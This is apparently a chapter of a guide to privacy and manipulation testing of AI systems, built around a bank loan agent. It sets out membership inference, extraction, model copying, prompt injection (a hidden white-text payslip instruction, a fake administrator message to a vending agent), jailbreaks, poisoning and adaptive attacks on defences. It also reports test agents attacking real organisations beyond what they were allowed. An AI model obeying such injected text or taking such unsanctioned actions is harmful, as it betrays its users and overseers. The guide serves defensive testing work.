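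Even at a low FPR, most flags may be false if few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 of a city's million residents. If an attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1% were run on every resident, it would flag 10 of those patients and 999 other people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags became much less reliable when members were rare and the model was well trained. The most confidently flagged records also changed from run to run, although LiRA's ranking of records by risk remained informative. A developer could use the ranking to decide which records need more protection, but unflagged records may still be at risk.

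The attack has had limited success against language models trained in the ordinary way. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at this scale. They reported the AUC, the probability that an attack rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models saw each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. For one small model, halving the data and showing each text twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

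Models may be more exposed after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.862 and 0.910 for two small language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The attack and data differed from those of Hayes and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason to test fine-tuned models separately. The AUC is an average, so a buyer should still ask for the TPR at a low FPR.

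A buyer should also ask where the non-training texts came from. Hayes and colleagues point out that several studies with AUCs of around 0.8 used texts written after the model's training ended, so the attacks may have succeeded by recognising newer material. Hardly anyone can afford to train dozens of comparison models the size of a frontier model, so testers use weaker attacks on the largest models, and a low score from a weak attack is poor evidence of privacy.

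### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits every possible membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The developer adds carefully measured random noise during training, so that the finished model would be much the same with or without any one record. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much difference a record can make, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. *That which we call private* (2019) credits Hall and colleagues with the resulting bound on membership inference:

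TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. In a test on 10,000 training records and 10,000 other records, an attacker who wrongly flagged 10 of the others could expect to correctly flag at most 27 training records. The bound weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same FPR, it is 0.74% when ε = 2, and it reaches 100% when ε is about 6.9, at which point it no longer limits the TPR.

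*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack that beats the bound disproves the developer's claim. If a tester measured a true positive rate of 1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, on enough records to rule out chance, ε would have to be at least 2.3, and a claim of ε = 1 would be false. If the attack failed, the claim could still be false.

Such claims are sometimes wrong. The same researchers audited 12 open-source software libraries by inspecting their internal calculations and found 13 privacy violations. The mathematical proof covers the algorithm, so a deployed system gets the proven bound only if its code implements the algorithm correctly. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) lists common pitfalls of this kind, which it calls "privacy hazards".

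Even with correct code, the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Repeated sequences count separately, and some documents could appear up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε to 14, and the bound is then useless at an FPR of 0.1%. A person whose details appear in many documents also has less protection than ε ≤ 2 suggests.

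The developers looked for memorised text in about a million training samples and found none, so the model may protect privacy better than the bound guarantees. The protection reduced the model's usefulness, which the developers compare to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The bound applies only to the training stage in which the developer used differential privacy. If the loan agent's vendor used it only when fine-tuning a model on the bank's files, the data from the model's original training would remain exposed. The bound also does not cover account histories that the agent looks up while it runs, which an attacker might obtain through prompt injection. It does not stop a model from learning general patterns that help an attacker guess a person's details, whether or not that person was in the training data.

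### Extraction of memorised text

An extraction test checks whether a generative model will reproduce its training text. Extraction needs its own test because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction.

The tester usually starts with text known to be in the training data. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and counts a success if the model continues with the other 50 exactly. Some testers also count near-copies, and VaultGemma's developers allowed differences of up to 10%. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines extraction more generally, as output that falls within a set of protected content that the defender specifies. A buyer who wants this test should therefore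 agree with the tester in advance on which texts to protect.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single attempt can miss a leak. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability that a model would produce a passage, and counted 0.1% or more as extraction. Even a low probability can indicate memorisation, because a model that gave each of 50 tokens a 90% chance would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words, which an average across all the books would have hidden.

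Commercial models have filters and safety training that should make extraction harder. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. In single runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT runs required a jailbreak. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures because the settings differed. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results show that safeguards can fail but not how well current ones work.

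Fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced on average about 7% of the words in 81 test books, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories had little effect.

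These percentages combine 100 attempts per excerpt and count matches as short as five words, so a user would see far less in one answer. Still, the long passages are strong evidence that the models had memorised the books earlier and that safety training had only hidden this. A vendor that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot rely on extraction tests of the original model.

Results for famous books may not apply to personal data, because models memorise repeated text more readily and a customer's letter may appear only once in the training data. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the outputs classified as memorised. This is encouraging, but a developer's own sample can miss rare leaks.

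To test for leaks, a developer can plant invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and later check whether the model reveals them. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) cautions in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that canaries can exaggerate the risk to ordinary records, because random text stands out from the rest of the data. A vendor can still use them to compare two ways of fine-tuning on the same files.

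### Copying a model through its outputs

Researchers also use "extraction" to mean copying the model itself. In *Caliber* (2026), the attacker has an ordinary subscription, sends queries of any kind, and trains a copy on the scores the model returns. A different kind of attack recovers the model's parameters. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that researchers recovered parts of production language models this way in 2024.

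According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues first formalised the problem in 2016, when they made close copies of decision trees and other simple models with a moderate number of queries. Later work distinguished accuracy, where the copy matches the original on ordinary inputs, from fidelity, where it also matches on adversarial ones. A business rival may need only accuracy, but a fraudster who wants to rehearse a loan application needs fidelity, because the copy is useful only if it makes the same mistakes as the bank's model.

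A useful test report includes how often the copy's outputs match the original's, how many queries the copying took and what they cost. If a copy matched 95% of the decisions made by a bank's credit model after 5,000 queries, the bank should worry. If it took 50 million queries, the bank could probably prevent the attack by limiting how many queries each customer can make.

The report should also say whether the developer noticed the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query may look innocent and that suspicious signs build up only over many requests, so a developer has to monitor traffic as a whole. *Caliber* adds that heavy legitimate users resemble copiers in the number and kinds of queries they send, so a provider cannot reliably tell them apart. A fair test of the monitoring should therefore include legitimate heavy users and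 count how many it wrongly flags.

Copying mostly harms the model's owner, but it can also endanger the public. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers copied a medical language model using harmless queries, and the copy lost safety behaviour that the original had. Testing whether a model can be copied is most useful for models that are expensive to build and models that people have a reason to game, such as credit and fraud models.

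### When to test and when to leave a test out

Health data needs these tests because just knowing that someone is in a dataset can reveal a diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer explains that if everyone in a dataset has a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour is in it also learns that the neighbour has the disease, even if no column records it. Biometric data needs them because people cannot change their faces after a leak. Models fine-tuned on customer data need them because the datasets are often small and confidential, and developers may train on them several times.

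Domingo-Ferrer doubts that the risk is serious in most other cases. Unless the training data covers a whole population, a record that seems to be the neighbour's may belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. If the matching people have different incomes, the attacker does not learn the neighbour's income. The paper also cites a review in which no membership attack was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate, well-trained model.

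This is a good argument against treating every trained model as a copy of its training data. But it concerns whether an attacker can be *certain*, and an insurer or employer might act on a strong suspicion. Domingo-Ferrer also argues, correctly, that exhaustive search cannot feasibly reconstruct an item containing 64 or more bits of information. But the researchers who recovered whole books did not need to search, because the models output the text.

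An organisation can reasonably skip a test if it can explain why the leak or copying could not happen or would not matter. A model trained only on readings from factory machines has no personal records to reveal, and a company that publishes its model's parameters need not test whether customers can copy it. Removing names from the training data is a weaker reason, because a combination of job, postcode and age can still identify someone.

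As described so far, the bank's agent looks up customer records, but nobody trains the model on them. If the contracts also forbid the vendor and the model company from training on what the agent sends them, the bank can skip membership inference and extraction tests for those records and focus on whether the agent discloses what it looks up. The bank should record why it skipped the tests and what changes would make them necessary. If the vendor later fine-tunes the model on past loan applications, the bank should ask for both tests on the new version before using it.

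## Testing whether a system can be manipulated

A manipulation test measures what an attacker can make a system do, whereas a leak test measures what an attacker can learn from it. For example, an attacker might make the system misjudge a loan application or email a customer's records to a stranger. Most manipulation tests use one of five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Harm tested for | Parts of the system in scope | Usual measure |
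|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user overrides the developer's instructions | Model, standing instructions, tools | Share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the system broke an instruction |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider makes an agent act against its user | Model, retrieval, tools, permissions, memory | Share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
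| Jailbreak | A model gives help that its owner forbids | Model and filters | Share of forbidden requests that got a useful answer, graded by severity |
| Altered input (evasion) | A classifier misjudges a case | Classifier and the software that prepares its input | Success rate within a stated limit on changes to the input |
| Poisoned data | Planted records change later behaviour | Training data, retrieval database, memory | Number of planted records, and how often they have the intended effect |

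Direct prompt injections and jailbreaks both come from the user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the user gets past the developer's instructions, which is a direct injection, or the model's rules about harmful content, which is a jailbreak. For example, an applicant who persuades the bank's agent to disclose its confidential lending rules has carried out a direct injection, while one who gets it to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it.

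### A hostile payslip

Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip containing a line of white text on a white background, which a loan officer opening the file would not see. The text is an instruction for the agent to record a higher income and to email the applicant another customer's account history.

Even if the model company found in testing that its model nearly always ignored instructions in hostile documents, that is weak evidence about the bank's agent, because the attack also depends on parts the model company never had. The vendor's file converter determines whether the white text reaches the model and whether it arrives marked as untrusted. The lookup tool may accept any account number, or only that of the applicant whose file is open. The email tool may send messages at once or wait for the loan officer's approval. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, an instruction saved in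 those notes may also affect the next applicant.

Any of these parts can turn a small weakness in the model into a serious breach, or stop an attack that has already manipulated the model. So the tester has to run the whole application, with the permissions it will have when deployed, and check what happened to the records and the mailbox.

The agent's own account of its work is not enough to show whether it was manipulated. For most attacks in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary of urgent messages. At the bank, the agent might produce an assessment that looks normal but uses the wrong income.

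The tester should also submit the same payslip without the hidden line. If the agent recommends the loan either way, the attack may have changed nothing. The tester should include honest payslips too, since an agent that rejected every file would resist every attack.

Wallace and colleagues attacked a complete system in OpenAI's office, where an agent made by Andon Labs runs a vending machine business and talks to customers on Slack. Their automated attacker, GPT-Red, received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used invented details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. More training might make the model less likely to act on such messages, but the surrounding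 software could simply check who sent them.

### What public competitions found

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents, sponsored by AISI and several leading developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, without knowing which model they faced. In one job, an assistant had access to patients' medical records. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the UK and US government institutes reviewed appeals.

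The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The published average is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The difference was largest for prohibited actions, where the rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own targets and methods, but the difference is large enough to justify testing documents and tool results separately from the chat window.

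The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most did so in nearly all of them. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a second competition, on indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A buyer needs both the success rate, which indicates how hard each attack was, and the share of scenarios broken, which indicates how much of the agent's work was open to attack.

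The success rate of attacks also varied with the agent's job. It was 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable than average when operating a computer, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker often lacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert with more time could probably do better.

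The organisers' most useful finding for buyers is that some attacks work on several models. They took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier that tests its agent only with attacks that worked on weak models may therefore overestimate how well the agent resists manipulation. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to write a new attack for each target.

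Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people for finding faults in agents running in the software that companies ship. Such a contest can expose faults in file converters and permissions, which a simulated job leaves out.

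### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many suppliers add a defence to the model, such as a filter for hostile instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not designed for the particular defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

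They used four methods: following the model's gradients (which show how small changes to an input affect the output), training another language model to attack, searching through variations of promising attacks, and an online competition with more than 500 people. They tested four kinds of defence:

- **Extra instructions.** Some defences mark which text the model should trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted document. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
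- **Training on known attacks.** One model had a success rate of 2% on a standard set of injections. Adaptive search raised it to 96%.
- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Some successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block honest ones.
- **Secret checks.** One defence runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and looks for suspicious repeated actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

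These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test. The attackers also had advantages that a loan applicant would lack. For instance, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after every try. Still, the original near-zero rates depended on weak attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. That is a sensible standard for claims of robustness, but a bank may still reasonably install a filter that stops only careless fraudsters, as the researchers acknowledge. The bank should not relax the agent's permissions just because the filter did well against a fixed list of attacks.

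### Jailbreaks, altered inputs and poisoned data

Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an injection. A tester can check whether an injection made the system send an email, but has to judge whether a jailbroken answer about chemistry would help someone poison people. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation, because the answer gives the attacker little new information. SecurityWeek reported a dispute over examples that a researcher had presented as jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

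A count of jailbreaks is more informative when it is graded by severity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested, but resisted prompt injection at least as well as its predecessor. A good result on prompt injection is therefore not evidence that a model will refuse a malicious user.

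To test a classifier, the tester alters an input and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 950 of 1,000 forged payslips, but only 400 after a tester makes small changes to the images. Its detection rate under attack is 40%, and the report should specify how large the changes were. For a credit model that uses tabular data, the tester should make only changes that an applicant could really make, such as opening another account or moving money between accounts, and not changes such as adding ten years to the applicant's age.

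Programs are especially good at this kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms that needed little computation broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Tests should include the software that resizes or compresses images, since it may remove the attacker's changes or create new vulnerabilities.

Poisoning is harder for a buyer to test, because the buyer does not know what triggers a backdoor. The developer can measure the risk by planting its own harmless trigger in a copy of the training data and counting how many records it takes to change the model's behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed barely grew with model size, so a huge training set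 may offer little protection. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment did not include frontier-size models.

A buyer can directly test how vulnerable a system is to poisoned retrieval data. The bank can add a false document to a test copy of its lending rules, then measure how often the agent retrieves the document and how often doing so changes its assessment. If the agent retrieves the document in 40% of relevant cases and follows it in half of those, the attack succeeds in 20% of relevant cases. The bank should also check who can edit the real rules, since even a model that followed them perfectly would apply a false rule that looked official.

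### Prompt-injection figures from 2026

Developers publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August update, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's July card. Digital Applied's *Prompt Injection Robustness* (2026) and two VentureBeat articles cover other Claude models released this year.

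| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by GPT-Red | Average per attempt | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
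| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Replayed competition attacks | 1 | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same | 100 | Near zero | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

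Resistance has improved. On the Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in its card. These figures should not be assumed to apply to the newest Claude models, which Anthropic described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

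These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, and just as much on how successes are counted. In a browser test of the older Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same model's success rate as 4.7% after one very strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The tests differed in other ways too, but Anthropic's figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while The Decoder's figures are the chance that at least one attack succeeds, which is usually much higher. Fable 5's 0.41% also appears to be a rate per attempt, since Digital Applied compares it with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

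The setting can matter more than either. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but repeated attacks through a graphical interface usually succeeded. The loan agent needs its own test because neither setting resembles a bank's document system. Anthropic's best results for Opus 5 apply to Anthropic's own software, and a vendor that builds on the model may not have the same safeguards.

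Part of the progress may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on them and then used GPT-Red to test it. Wallace and colleagues withheld some attacks, datasets and an entire field of tasks from training, but an outside attacker with different methods would be a more independent check. However, their test left out safeguards used around the model in real products, so the published rate could be too high.

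### Fixed test sets, automated attackers and human experts

A fixed test set costs little to run and lets a buyer compare two versions of a system under the same conditions. It can show that an old fault has returned, but it misses attacks nobody had thought of when it was compiled. A set can also lose its value quickly. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from Dziemian's competition against GPT-5.6, none succeeded, apart from one that the judge had scored wrongly. In the same scenarios, fresh attacks from GPT-Red still succeeded nearly 4% of the time. On the hardest material withheld from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

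Automated attackers can try thousands of variations and adjust after each failure. GPT-Red sends a draft attack to the target and revises it based on the response before submitting a final version. In ten data-theft tasks, it kept finding new attacks after an ordinary GPT-5.5 model had stopped making progress on the harder tasks. But its operators choose the goal and where it may insert text, so it will miss a neighbouring tool that has no access control unless someone includes that tool in the test.

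Programs seem to have overtaken people at finding injections within a year. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of defences and scenarios, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. In 2026, GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate against GPT-5.1 than human attackers from the competition. Both comparisons were uneven, because the first pooled the efforts of many people and the second used average human results, although a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on that competition.

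People are still useful for deciding what to attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. A tester who knows banking might check what happens if two applicants share a surname, or if a payslip refers the agent to a forged policy document. Testers with this knowledge are expensive and their skill varies widely, so a report that mentions "expert red teaming" should describe the testers' experience and how long they worked.

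People should also check how attacks are scored. Many large tests use another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool this model too. They checked their own successful attacks by hand. For an agent, records of the emails it sent and the data it changed are stronger evidence than a model's rating of its answer.

A bank with a limited budget could use a fixed set of tests to catch known faults and an automated attacker to search within each scenario. Its human testers could then focus on choosing scenarios and probing the connections between tools.

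### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Testers often use a public list to decide what to test. OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, data poisoning, excessive agency (giving an agent more powers than it needs) and weaknesses in retrieval databases. A separate OWASP list for agents adds risks such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and poisoned memory.

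MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, with case studies. ATLAS covers an attack from early research on the target to the final theft or damage. This makes it better than OWASP's lists for planning a realistic multi-step attack, while OWASP's lists are convenient for reviewing an application's design.

| Fault | OWASP's 2025 list for language models | MITRE ATLAS |
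|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a payslip | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| An agent that can open any customer's account | Excessive agency | Attacker's use of the agent's tools |
| Poisoned training data | Data and model poisoning | Poisoning techniques |
| Altered image that fools a fraud classifier | No entry of its own | Evasion of a model |
| False answer with no attacker involved | Misinformation | Mostly outside its scope |

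Combining OWASP's list for language models with ATLAS gives better coverage than using either alone. A bank that used only the OWASP list could overlook its fraud classifier, and one that used only ATLAS could overlook honest mistakes. Even a completed list is weak evidence of safety, because a tester could tick "prompt injection" after pasting in five old attacks or after a team had spent six weeks testing the finished application. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have passed if tested only with fixed attacks.

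General lists also leave out harms specific to one business. The bank won't find in them that its agent must never treat a bonus as regular salary, or that a small change to one income figure can decide a loan. Some faults may appear only when parts of the system interact, for example when a harmless-looking memory feature carries text from one applicant's file into another's.

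## How much access and effort a test needs

A report that no attacks succeeded means little unless the reader knows the terms of the test. Whoever commissions the test and the people who carry it out should agree on these terms beforehand in an engagement document.

### What the engagement document should fix

For the bank's loan agent, the main entries might look like this:

| Term | Possible entry for the loan agent |
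|---|---|
| System version | The vendor's release of 2 November, using one fixed version of the language model |
| Settings | The standing instructions and randomness setting used in production; memory cleared after each attempt |
| Safeguards | Filters on for the main test and off for a second, shorter one |
| Components in scope | File converter, account lookup, email tool and approval screen, but not the bank's login servers |
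| Access | Two applicant accounts, one loan officer's account, the standing instructions and the tool logs |
| Time | Two testers for four weeks, plus automated attacks |
| Stopping rule | 300 automated attempts per scenario, whatever the results, unless somebody might be harmed |
| Protection of outsiders | Invented customers, a mailbox that delivers only to the testers, and a named person who can halt the test |

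Small differences in a model's version or settings can change a test result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that randomness settings can affect results in ways that show up only when someone re-runs the test. Re-running it requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules.

Turning the safeguards off changes what a test measures. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the filters that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them. That is a sensible way to study a model, but a reader who missed this detail would overestimate the danger of the product as sold. Testing with the filters on shows what customers are exposed to today, but it reveals little about what would happen if an attacker got past them. Running the same attacks both ways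 shows how much of the protection comes from the filters.

People often leave out the stopping rule. If a tester stops at the first success, and it comes on the fifth attempt, the report would give a success rate of 20%, even if the true rate was 2%. Stopping early after a run of failures is just as misleading. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing fifty times in a row, so a vendor who could end the test at that point would usually get a clean report.

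The terms should still let testers respond to unexpected findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors choose their own methods and measures, and adjust the scope as problems emerge. If the bank's testers discover in the second week that the agent can also reach the payment system, they should be able to add it to the scope. The terms need a procedure for such changes, and the final report should list them.

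### Keeping the test from harming outsiders

An agent can act on the world outside its test. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported no real-world harm and concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

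Telling the model what is off limits is not enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation with the model responsible for the most serious case. The model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

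The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) likewise warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit the agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests.

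Another option is to simulate everything, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra by using other language models to simulate the outside world. This removes the danger to outsiders, but a model may behave differently if it infers that it may be in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the scene may be simulated. That seems right, because the models' reasons for this inference were poor.

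The bank's test is much less dangerous, but an agent with a working mailbox could still send one customer's account history to another. A test copy of the database and a closed mailbox would prevent this. The engagement document should also cover what testers do if they find real customer data, including whom they tell and when they delete it.

### What an outside test is for

The amount of access a tester needs depends on the purpose of the test. In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment of frontier models:

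- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own tests and whether the results support its conclusions.
- **Robustness** applies different methods, chosen by the outsider, to see whether the developer's safety claims hold up. Adversarial testing belongs here.
- **Supplementation** adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field or during a busy period.

Confirmation mostly requires documents and the ability to re-run tests. The Forum suggests that assessors who cannot repeat every test focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It also advises developers to have their methods reviewed while they can still change the design. To test robustness, assessors need the freedom to choose the attacks and enough time to adjust them.

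Supplementation may require the deepest access of the three kinds of work, but it gives outsiders the least reason for confidence. The Forum acknowledges that it serves more to help the developer with its own assessment than to judge safety claims. A press release about "working with external experts" could describe any of the three kinds, so a buyer should ask which one took place.

The Forum says confirmation may be enough for a model far from dangerous capability thresholds, and suggests adding robustness work as a model gets closer. Its members build the models and would pay for the extra testing, so they benefit from keeping the requirement modest. Tying testing to capability still makes sense for frontier risks such as weapons development, but it works poorly for the loan agent, because even a fairly weak model can leak account histories if the software around it is carelessly built.

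### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors check more of the developer's claims themselves instead of taking them on trust.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Confidence it can support | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
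| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement that includes risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions accepted without checking, across systems and internal processes | Higher than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the least trust | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

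The level describes how far a reader can trust the audit's conclusion, so an AAL-2 audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. A long audit doesn't automatically reach a high level. Auditors who spent six months reading files that the company selected would still depend on the company's honesty.

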